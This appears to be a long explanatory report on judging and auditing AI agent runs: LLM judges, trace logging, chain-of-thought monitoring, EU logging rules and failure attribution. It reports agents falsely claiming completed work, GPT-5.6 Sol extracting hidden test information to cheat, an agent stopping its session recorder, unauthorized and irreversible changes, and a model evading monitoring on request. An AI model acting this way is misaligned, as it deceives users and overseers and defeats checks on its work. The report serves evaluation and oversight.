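Few companies can afford to have people read every trace, so many use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a trace and labels the run as a success or failure. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1) on 295 τ²-bench runs, with roughly equal numbers of true successes, false successes and honest failures. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating, which Advani combined into a failure score.

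The judges reviewed traces under several conditions. In the simplest, they received the whole trace and a question. In others, they followed a checklist, reviewed the trace turn by turn, or received a trace without the agent's final message or without anything the agent had written. In another version, three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

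The best combination, Sonnet 4.5 without the final message, separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. Several combinations did no better than guessing.

The reason seems to be that a false success ends in the same words as a true one. To tell them apart, the judge has to find the write call behind each claim and check that it worked and made the right change. In the airline run from the start of this report, that means noticing the error in line 5 and giving it more weight than the friendly confirmation in line 6. The judges mostly gave more weight to the agent's closing words than to such errors. For three of the judges, Advani compared runs that ended in confident language with runs that ended in an admission of failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, these judges gave the confident runs failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, whatever the actual outcome.

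This put honest agents at a disadvantage. When Advani paired false successes with honest failures, the judges gave the honest run the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs. Both runs had failed, so a perfect judge would have shown no preference.

Confident closing messages can't be the whole explanation, however. Removing the final message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and giving it the task specification produced an AUROC of 0.63. The checklist, which specifically covered whether the required calls had succeeded, didn't help either. The judges apparently had trouble checking a long list of actions against a request even without a confident closing message.

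Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weak evidence against the judges. The AppWorld test contained only failed runs, half with the status "success" and half with "fail". The judges had to say whether the task was complete, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

Repeating the τ²-bench test with newer judges would be worthwhile, since Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025 and the other four are older. The five judges tested only had to detect whether a run had failed, which should be easier than identifying the step that caused the failure.

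The judges' preference for confident runs also matters for training. Smyth and colleagues suggest that models may learn to overclaim because graders during training rate reports that claim complete work above reports that admit gaps. They didn't test this, but Advani's judges made the kind of mistake this explanation assumes. Smyth and colleagues also note that OpenAI has tried to correct the habit by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

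### A classifier that counts words

Advani trained a much simpler classifier, which did better than the judges. It counts the single words and two-word phrases in the agent's closing message, gives less weight to those that occur in most runs, and learns from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. It doesn't follow the conversation or check any claim.

How well this works depends on how similar the new runs are to the training data:

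| What was new to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the runs themselves | 0.94 |
| The model behind the agent | 0.91 |
| The tasks | 0.83 |
| The domain (airline instead of retail, or the reverse) | 0.67 |

The classifier's score on new tasks is the fairest one to compare with the judges' 0.64, because the classifier can't have memorized which of those tasks are hard. A neural network with 184 million parameters also reached 0.83 on new tasks, so the extra complexity didn't improve the score.

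To use the classifier in a new domain, a company would need labelled examples from that domain. Advani found that 100 examples of each class raised the AUROC of a linear version from 0.69 to 0.83. Someone has to produce those labels by checking the database. The wording of false reports also changes over time, and a classifier trained on runs from 2024 scored only 0.73 on newer ones.

Advani suggests using the classifier to choose which runs a person should read. When it flagged 10% of the runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. If about 69 of 1,000 runs were false successes, a reviewer would read 100 runs, find 50 of the false successes and miss 19. Flagging 20% of the runs would find 89% of the false successes, but more than two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

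At the same flag rate of 10%, the best judge found only 13% of the false successes. That is a poor result, but comparing it with the classifier's 72% overstates the gap. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the runs in the judge's test and about 7% in the classifier's. If 45 runs in 100 are false successes and a monitor may flag only 10, even a perfect monitor finds 22% of them. The AUROC figures don't have this problem, because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

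The 72% may also be too optimistic for new tasks, because it looks like a result for familiar ones. If the scores of good and bad runs form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to finding about 72% of bad runs at this flag rate, and an AUROC of 0.83 to finding about 45%.

The result may also be circular, because the labels come from phrases in the closing message and the classifier's input includes that message. "Has been" and "successfully" are among the classifier's most important features. Advani masked the 30 most important features, and performance barely fell. A classifier trained on everything except the closing message still scored 0.92. These checks are reassuring, but in both of them the test tasks apparently also appeared in the training data, so the classifier could have identified the difficult ones by their details.

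The classifier's main advantage is its speed. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge, so a company can use it to check every run. For important actions, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the environment.

A program can sometimes make that comparison with a simple rule. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested whether four open-weight models would promise things they couldn't deliver. In one condition, 10.4% of responses said a preference "has been saved" although the model had made no call to write to memory. To catch this, a monitor only has to detect the claim and check for the call.

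Smyth and colleagues divided the work similarly. Their program established which files the agent had touched, and the LLM judge only had to read what the agent claimed about them in its report. This is much easier for a language model than reconstructing what happened from the whole trace.

### Right result, broken procedure

Checking the database would catch most false successes, but it can also pass runs that should fail. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how common such "corrupt success" is, counting runs in which the agent broke a rule or misinformed somebody. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench.

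Their method applies six checks to the trace. Three compare what the agent said with what the tools returned, with the company's policy and with what the agent did. The fourth compares the agent's actions with the policy. The last two cover whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A successful run that fails any check counts as corrupt.

GPT-5 had the lowest rate of corruption, at about 27% of its successes in each domain. Mistral-Large-3 had the highest, at 76% in retail and 78% in the airline tasks. Leaving out the corrupt runs changed the ranking. Mistral-Large-3 completed more of the retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% versus 61%), but fewer without corruption (16% versus 27%).

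In one of GPT-5's corrupt runs, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member.

1. The agent looked up her profile, and the tool returned the membership level "regular".
2. She insisted on compensation for Gold members and asked the agent to escalate the case.
3. The agent transferred her to a member of staff with a summary that began "Gold member".

The grader required only that the agent look up the profile and leave the database unchanged, so this run received full marks. At a real airline, the next person to handle the case would have read a false statement that appeared to come from the airline's own records. Finding the error requires comparing two places in the trace, because neither looks wrong by itself.

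In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the correct flight but told the passenger that it left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 23:00. The database was correct, but the passenger would have arrived six hours early.

Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the LLM judge for these checks, which may seem odd after Advani's results. They gave it the policy and the correct solution, asked it several narrow questions, and required it to point to the turn where each violation occurred. They also read all 131 airline runs it had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124, so the judge was usually right when it reported a violation. They didn't check the runs it had passed in the same way, so we don't know how many violations it missed.

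The percentages combine serious violations with small ones. A run counts as corrupt if the agent cancels a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, but also if it tells a passenger that a cheap ticket can't be changed and doesn't mention an exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the violations would be better.

Some of the problems were in the benchmark. In one run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message ended the conversation, so the agent never made the booking. The run got full marks because the grader checked for an unchanged database. If the conversation had lasted one turn longer, the agent would have made the booking, which would have changed the database and failed the task.

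### Unwanted changes

An agent can also complete a task but damage something else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office-style tasks and looked for changes that the user hadn't authorized. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of these successful runs they also made an unauthorized change. Many tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the agent should have asked a question first. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%), which seems a better guide to how often agents with clear instructions make unauthorized changes.

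A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found 65 unsafe actions in agents' traces. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, the agent deleted software packages from its environment. In another, it stopped the program that was recording its session, and the grader still scored the task as solved.

The same work also compares how agents recover from mistakes in different environments. In software engineering, agents overlooked the mistake while reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. A good test suite can make up for an agent's failure to notice its mistakes, as long as it tests for the right thing.

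### Passed tests, insecure code

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, by Bai, Waseem and colleagues, shows that agents' code can pass functional tests and still have security flaws that the tests don't cover. The researchers checked the code at four levels: whether it was valid Python, whether it passed the available functional tests, whether a standard tool found known security flaws in it, and how easily an attacker could exploit it, as estimated by a scoring formula. Code that passed the functional tests but failed either security check became a candidate. A manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates, including 39 in which the agent had made a real but incomplete attempt at a defense.

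In one task, the agent had to repair code that built an operating-system command from user-supplied text. An attacker could include extra commands in that text. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless input, so the code passed.

In the most common pattern, with 42 cases, the agent kept a dangerous function that was already in the code. In 41 others, the repair introduced a new vulnerability. Incomplete defenses were on average the easiest to exploit, according to the scoring formula. They may also be the hardest for a human reviewer to notice, because the code appears to handle the problem.

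Several of the systems had a second agent that reviewed the first one's code, but this reviewer rarely caught the flaw. In one case, a planning agent left out the requirement that users should only be able to read files in a certain folder. The programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent checked only that the code included everything in the plan, so neither caught the omission.

All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose the tasks to find as many kinds of failure as possible. The rate of 170 failures in 1,030 traces is therefore a poor estimate of how often current agents write insecure code. The true number for these runs may also be higher, since nobody reviewed the code that passed both security checks. But a test with harmless input can't show how a program handles an attack, whether an older or newer model wrote it.

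### One model, three scores

An agent can also get a good score by exploiting the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the agent can run.

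METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

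The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

- If a run with cheating counts as a failure, which is METR's standard rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards these runs, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval stretches from 13 to 11,400 hours. Several of the longest and most informative tasks then have no data left.
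- If the runs count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR writes that this didn't change its conclusions.

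Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of these tasks honestly. The two lower estimates also depend on somebody finding the cheating, so a run with undetected cheating counts as a success even in the lowest estimate.

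## What must a trace record, and how far can it be trusted?

METR's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether someone noticed the cheating, and a reader can only notice what the trace contains. After a failure, a reader usually wants to know what the model saw, what it did, what effect that had, and on whose authority it acted. Ordinary logs often don't answer these questions. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practical guide, warns that a company can log everything without an error and still be unable to answer them.

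| Question | What to record | In the airline run |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model see? | The full input of each model call | The airline's instructions, the customer's request and the earlier tool results |
| | Versions of the model, instructions, tools and settings | The refund rules in force that day |
| What did it do, and with what effect? | Arguments and raw result of each tool call | `change_booking` with a refund of 686 |
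| | Errors with their original cause | "refund not authorised" instead of "tool failed" |
| | The state before and after each write call | The old flight, both times |
| On whose authority? | The person or scheduled job behind the run, and the agent's permissions | The customer's login, and an agent account that may change flights but not pay refunds |
| | Approvals | The member of staff who allowed the refund, or a note that nobody did |

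The harness can collect most of this. The complete input is in one place only at the moment before the model call, so Darinor recommends saving a copy then, along with a hash (a short code computed from the data, which changes if anyone alters the data). If storage is limited, Darinor would hash everything and keep full copies of whatever is hardest to recreate, mainly search results and entries from the agent's memory. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but it can't restore a deleted one.

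A trace must record the assembled input sent to the model as well as the messages, because the harness may change the messages before they reach the model. In the Codex bug where the harness shortened a long conversation and left out the edited files, the message log would still have mentioned those files. Only the assembled input would have shown that the model no longer received that information.

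A tool's result records only what the tool reported doing. To record the actual effect, the harness has to read the booking before and after the write call and save both versions, which adds two reads per write. A refund can take days to reach a card, so the second read sometimes has to happen much later.

A trace should record on whose authority an agent acted. Dodds (2026), in *An AI agent audit log for production access*, imagines a company that learns on Monday that somebody voided a batch of invoices over the weekend. Several agents can reach the billing system. If they share an API key, the secret code a program uses to log in, the billing system's log shows the key but not which agent, person or conversation was behind the change. Dodds would record the identity the work ran under, whether it started from a chat or a schedule, what code ran and what it returned. He would also record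 who switched each scheduled job on or off, since the cause may be a job that somebody started months ago. He is promoting a product that keeps such a log, but a shared key hides who used it regardless of which product the company buys.

The record of an approval needs more than the word "approved". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide and a route for escalation as evidence of human oversight. It would also be sensible to save the text the reviewer saw, because someone who approved "update booking K7Q2" may not have known that the update included a refund.

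### One tool call as a span

OpenTelemetry, the open standard that Pathak and colleagues used, has conventions for generative AI. These are agreed names for spans and their fields, so that one program can read traces from many kinds of agents. The span for the agent's whole handling of a request is called `invoke_agent`, a model call is usually `chat`, and a tool call is `execute_tool`. Every span carries the trace's ID and, except for the first, the ID of its parent. From these links, a program can rebuild the airline run as a tree:

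```
invoke_agent airline-agent
    chat
    execute_tool get_booking
    chat
    execute_tool search_flights
    chat
    execute_tool change_booking      (error)
    chat                             (false confirmation)
```

If the agent starts a subagent, the subagent's spans belong under the operation that started it. When the harness loses the parent's ID at that point, the subagent's work looks like an unrelated run.

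The failed call in line 5 could be recorded as the span below. The values are invented, and the last column follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Field | Value | Should the harness record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Span name | `execute_tool change_booking` | Yes |
| Trace, span and parent IDs | `9c41`, `5e02`, `1a7f` | Yes, as for any child span |
| Start and end | 14:02:16.1, 14:02:16.4 | Yes, as for any span |
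| Status | error | Yes, if the call failed |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `change_booking` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_03` | Recommended if available |
| `error.type` | `refund_not_authorised` | Required if the call failed |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | booking K7Q2, 18 May, refund 686 | Only if the user opts in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | empty, because the call failed | Only if the user opts in |

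With the default settings, the last two rows would be missing. A reader would learn that a booking change failed, but not which booking or how much money was involved.

The field `error.type` holds only the category of an error. The "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" alert in Wu's system also gave only a category. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, therefore asks developers to include the error message and the stack trace (the list of functions that were running when the error occurred). It also tells them to copy a failed tool call's error status to the parent span. In the airline run, that would have changed the "completed" in line 7 to an error.

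Tool errors are common, and agents often correct the call and finish the task. If every error marks its parent as failed, as this rule requires, engineers will soon ignore the mark. It may work better to copy an error to its parent only when it comes from a write call that the agent never repeated successfully.

The conventions also leave gaps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the model the harness requested (such as `gpt-4`) and the model that answered (such as `gpt-4-0613`). But the full list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has none for the person behind a run, an approval, or the state before and after a write call, so developers have to add these themselves. Cloudflare, which runs agents for other companies on its network, adds a `tool_approval` span, for example.

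The field names aren't stable yet either. The conventions still have the status "Development", and every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that searches for the old name finds nothing in new traces, which looks the same as having no problems. Darinor advises using the settled names but not relying on experimental ones for the most important evidence.

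### A search that found nothing

Sentry's *Debugging our AI search assistant with agent tracing* describes a failure that a team could explain only with the full input. Sentry sells software that collects errors and traces, and its assistant turns customers' plain-English questions into Sentry's search syntax.

While testing the assistant, the team noticed that searches on customer-defined numerical fields returned no results. For example, a shop might record how many items were in the cart at each purchase and ask for purchases with more than ten. The assistant would return an empty list even though such purchases existed.

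1. The team filtered the traces by time, agent and their own e-mail address to find the run.
2. The timeline showed the instructions the model had received, its output and its tool calls.
3. From a tool call, the team followed a link to the request that the agent had sent to Sentry's own servers.
4. The harness had used the result of that request to write a list of available fields into the model's instructions. The list contained only the bare name of each field. Sentry's syntax needs a longer form for these fields, such as `tags[bug_predictions_count, number]`.
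5. The team wrote a new automatic test that reproduced the failure, and fixed the list.
6. After installing the fix, they ran the same search again. The trace now showed the corrected instructions and the right parameter in the search, and the results appeared.

The model's response was reasonable given the names it had received. A trace with only tool names, timings and statuses would have shown a successful search that found nothing. Reading the assistant's source code might not have helped much either, because the harness filled in the list at run time.

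Sentry sells the tool it praises here, and this is one case that went well. The team already knew the search had failed, and they could find the run because it was their own. The trace helped them explain the failure, but it hadn't alerted them to it.

### Nothing found, or not allowed to look?

An empty result can also mean that the agent had no permission to see the data, as in Wu's 60-day backup failure. OpenTelemetry's fields can distinguish this from a search that found nothing, provided that the harness records results. If a search runs and finds nothing, the result field contains an empty list and there is no `error.type`. If the database refuses the search, `error.type` contains the refusal and the result field stays empty.

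This depends on the tool reporting a refusal as an error, and many tools don't. A database can be set up to filter out rows an account isn't allowed to see, so a search by the wrong account succeeds and returns an empty list. Some services return "not found" for private records so that strangers can't learn that the records exist.

A tool can make an empty result easier to interpret by recording what it searched. "0 of 3,412 bookings matched" and "this account can see 0 bookings" are both empty results, but only the second points to a permission problem. If the number of hidden records is sensitive, the tool can write it to the trace and leave it out of the model's input.

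### What may be missing

Instructions, messages and outputs often contain personal data. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, tracing software should not record them unless the user opts in, because of storage costs, legal requirements and the need to control access to personal data separately from technical data. For testing, the conventions suggest storing the content directly on the spans. For live systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, they recommend storing it elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference on the span.

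Products differ in what they record by default. Cloudflare supports several toolkits for building agents. One of them, Think, stores no messages or tool data by default, while another, Flue, stores everything. A team that moves from Flue to Think and keeps the default settings could lose messages and tool data from its traces. Cloudflare may also cut off long messages and tool results, and it warns that its traces are not "a complete or lossless record of a conversation".

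Some companies also keep only a random sample of traces. This works for measuring average speed, but not for investigating a single complaint. If a company keeps 5% of traces, there is a 95% chance that the trace of the run a customer complains about is missing. OpenTelemetry recommends running any code that uploads message content on every call, including calls outside the sample.

Providers also delete traces after a set period. Cloudflare keeps them for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid one. The product Dodds describes keeps records for about 30 days, and Darinor gives the same figure for OpenAI's API, or zero for customers with an agreement that nothing is stored. Under any of these limits, traces from the start of Wu's backup failure would have been deleted before anyone found the cause. A company that needs traces for longer must copy them to its own storage.

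### Who can change the record?

A log is weak evidence about an agent that can write to it. In one run from *Locating Hidden Failures*, the agent stopped the program that was recording its session. An agent that follows hidden instructions in a web page could also delete or rewrite the record of its actions, if its tools can reach the stored log.

Darinor's solution is an append-only store. The harness writes to it through an account that can add records but can't read, change or delete them, and the people who review traces use a different account. The store also has to be separate from any database or folder that the agent's tools can open.

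This stops an agent from changing past entries, but an agent that can run code on the same machine as the harness may still be able to steal the harness's login and add false entries, or stop the harness so that no new entries arrive. Numbering the entries exposes gaps. Each entry can also contain the hash of the one before it, so that removing or changing an entry breaks the chain at that point. A watchdog like the one Gray described can raise an alarm when entries stop.

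Even a log that nobody has altered can be wrong, because the code that writes it can have bugs, as Wu's weekly review script did. So comparing the log with the bank's refunds each night is still worthwhile.

### Can written reasoning explain an action?

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act or answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the output. It may not be faithful, because the model generates it like any other text, and parts of the input can influence the action without appearing in the reasoning.

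In the airline run, for instance, the reasoning before line 6 might read "the change went through, so I should confirm it". That would be useful evidence that the model misread the error in line 5. But the reasoning might not mention the error, and then a reader couldn't tell whether the model had overlooked it or had noticed it and left it out.

In a mid-2025 paper, researchers including several from OpenAI argued that chains of thought are a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, Gizmodo reports. One reassurance was that models weren't good at hiding things in their chains of thought. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a test called CoT-Control and found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought.

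OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and other tests suggested that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The evasion results come mostly from tests in which someone asked for evasion, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

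Future traces may record even less of a model's reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps.

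Some providers don't release the model's reasoning. Darinor suggests saving the model's full input and the descriptions of its tools instead, so a reviewer can at least see what the decision was based on. Where the reasoning is available, it is best used to find claims to check against the rest of the trace. If it contains "I checked the booking", the trace should also contain a `get_booking` span at that point, which the harness writes when the tool runs. A reader can't check statements about the model's motives this way.

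### What the law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging for high-risk systems. National Law Review gives AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The requirement probably covers an agent that screens job applicants but not an airline's booking agent.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or major changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and supervise it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for some biometric systems, whose logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

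Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

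These duties don't apply yet. The EU changed the timetable with an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the relevant part of the AI Act now applies from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit assessment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
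- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, or are such a product themselves.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to keep all the data it needs to check compliance, according to the Council of the European Union's version (2026). This power covers the systems the Office supervises directly, including many whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model.

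Six months is much longer than the default retention periods of the products above, so a company that relies on those defaults would not keep its logs long enough. But Article 12 does not mention full model inputs or raw tool results, so a log of times, tool names and errors might satisfy the law and still be useless for explaining a case like Sentry's.

### How much to keep

The number of spans is rarely a good reason to record less. Cloudflare's paid plan includes 20 million spans a month and charges $0.60 for each additional million. The airline run in the tree above has eight spans, so ten million such runs in a month would produce 80 million spans and cost $36 on top of the plan, though the software can add more spans of its own.

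Storing full inputs takes far more space, because every model call receives the whole conversation so far. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The inputs then add up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, although the run contains only 100,000 tokens of unique text. The harness can avoid most of this duplication by storing each message once and recording which messages each model call received, in order. If it replaces earlier messages with a summary, it has to store the summary too.

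Privacy is the harder problem. A full trace of a customer's conversation may contain a name, an address and a travel plan, and anyone who steals the traces gets all of these details. Replacing personal details with hashes does little to protect short ones. A booking code of four letters or digits has only about 1.7 million possible values, so a laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret stored elsewhere, prevents this and still lets a reader check that a refund went to the card that paid for the ticket.

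A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the trace for different lengths of time. Records of write calls, errors, approvals, identities and the state before and after each write take little space, so a company could keep them for every run for at least six months. It could store the full inputs separately, let fewer people read them, and delete them sooner unless someone has disputed the run. If inputs were deleted after 30 days, an airline that discovered the missing $686 in the third month could still establish that the refund had failed and that the customer had received a confirmation, but not whether the model had received the full error message.

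## How is the step that caused a failure found?

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. This isn't easy even with a complete trace. An ordinary program can stop with an exception at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent may make a bad decision early on whose effects appear only much later. A developer who fixes the step where the problem became visible may well see the same failure again.

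### The step that would have saved the run

Most research on failure attribution uses a counterfactual definition. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if correcting the agent's action at that step and continuing from there would have made the run succeed. Several steps can meet this condition, so researchers usually pick the earliest one and call it the decisive step.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction turns a failed run into a successful one. In symbols, it is the smallest i for which Z(τᵢ) = 0, where τᵢ is the failed run with step i corrected, and Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds.

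In the airline run, the agent requested the flight change and the refund in a single call (line 5). The airline's system refused because the agent's account isn't allowed to issue refunds. The agent could have changed only the flight and passed the refund to staff. It could still have done this after the error, instead of sending the false confirmation in line 6. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so the decisive step is the earlier one, line 5. The customer has more reason to complain about line 6, and a developer should probably fix both.

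A trace records only the failed run, so people who label the decisive step have to imagine the corrected one. This is slow work. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) spent 20 to 24 minutes labelling each of 115 failed runs, about 43 hours in total. The labels are also often ambiguous, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), and choosing one can take a lot of expertise in the agent's field.

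Definitions of the step that caused a failure also differ. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. In one of their runs, an earlier team had marked a mistake by a web-browsing agent, but the system recovered by switching to an agent that reads files. The run failed only later, when an agent made up a file path, so Barke and colleagues marked that step instead.

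### The Who&When benchmark

That earlier label came from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in May 2025 and that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the responsible agent and step. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. People designed the teams in the other 58 runs, which are much longer. Naagarajan and Streif count an average of 52 steps in these runs, though another paper gives 29.

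Who&When tests three ways of asking an LLM judge for the decisive step:

- **Whole trace:** The judge reads everything and names a step.
- **Step by step:** The judge receives the trace one step at a time and decides at each step whether this is the mistake.
- **Halving:** The judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. A run of 52 steps takes at most six decisions, but one wrong decision early on can't be undone.

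The first results that Zhang, Yin and colleagues reported were poor, with the correct step in at most 25% of the short runs and 9% of the long ones. Current models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, mainly investigate the internal activations of small models, but they also tested five commercial ones:

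| Model | Short runs: correct step | Short runs: correct agent | Long runs: correct step | Long runs: correct agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 62% | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 65% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 57% | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 62% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 67% | 36% | 82% |

Judging from the exact percentages, the test used only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra therefore leads on the short runs by a single run, and the gap between 25% and 39% on the long runs is four runs. Opus 4.8 was correct on 11 of the 28 long runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%. These samples are too small to rank the models, although the results do show that the models beat the benchmark's first judges.

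Finding the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step. Opus 5 named the correct agent in 23 of the 28 long runs but the correct step in only 10. Knowing the agent narrows the search, but that agent may have taken dozens of steps.

The way of asking also affects how often the correct step is found. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried all three ways on the full set of 184 runs with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Halving found the correct step most often (32% to 38%) and reading the whole trace least often (15% to 18%). A judge that read the whole trace landed within three steps of the labelled step in 61% to 73% of runs. This is less useful than it sounds, because in a nine-step run, a guess of step 5 is within three steps of the label whenever the label is anywhere from step 2 to step 8.

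All of these judges depend on what the trace contains. Zheng and colleagues note that on TraceElephant, a newer benchmark, judges can be substantially more accurate when given complete traces.

### A rule that reads nothing

Naagarajan and Streif raise a more serious objection to such scores. They ran agents based on two Llama 3.1 models on τ-bench and compared several methods of finding the decisive step against always choosing the last step of the run. Choosing the last step was correct in 67% of the larger model's failed airline runs, 88% of the smaller model's failed airline runs and 96% of the smaller model's failed retail runs. A GPT-4o judge and the researchers' own methods all did worse.

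The rule succeeds because of how the steps were labeled. Most of these agents failed by giving up, so no step made the task impossible. The researchers still had to label one, and by convention they chose the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Some runs were also trivially short, with the agent taking only one step in 14 of the smaller model's 34 failed airline runs.

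To correct for this, Naagarajan and Streif subtract the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content of the run. They call the result positional lift:

positional lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule

They consider three rules: always name the first step, always name the middle step, or always name the last step. To avoid overstating the rules' accuracy, they choose the best rule on half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half, then repeat this with many different splits. On the retail runs above, a judge with 90% accuracy would have a lift of −6 points. On the short Who&When runs, where always naming the first step is correct 16% of the time, a judge with 50% accuracy would have a lift of +34 points.

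Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to ten published results on Who&When, and six of them beat the best positional rule by more than chance would explain. The highest result came from RAFFLES, a system that was correct on 52% of the short runs. The benchmark's own best result on the long runs was 8.6%, below the 12.1% achieved by always naming the last step.

A more flexible rule sets an even higher baseline. Always naming the second step is correct on 26% of the short runs, slightly more than the best judge in the original Who&When study. Always naming the ninth step is correct on 13% of the long runs. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare their models with any such rule, but the models score roughly 17 to 26 percentage points higher than these rules on the short runs and 12 to 26 points higher on the long runs. So current models probably do find mistakes by reading the runs. The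 evidence is thin for the weakest result on the long runs, which had seven correct answers where the rule would have produced about four.

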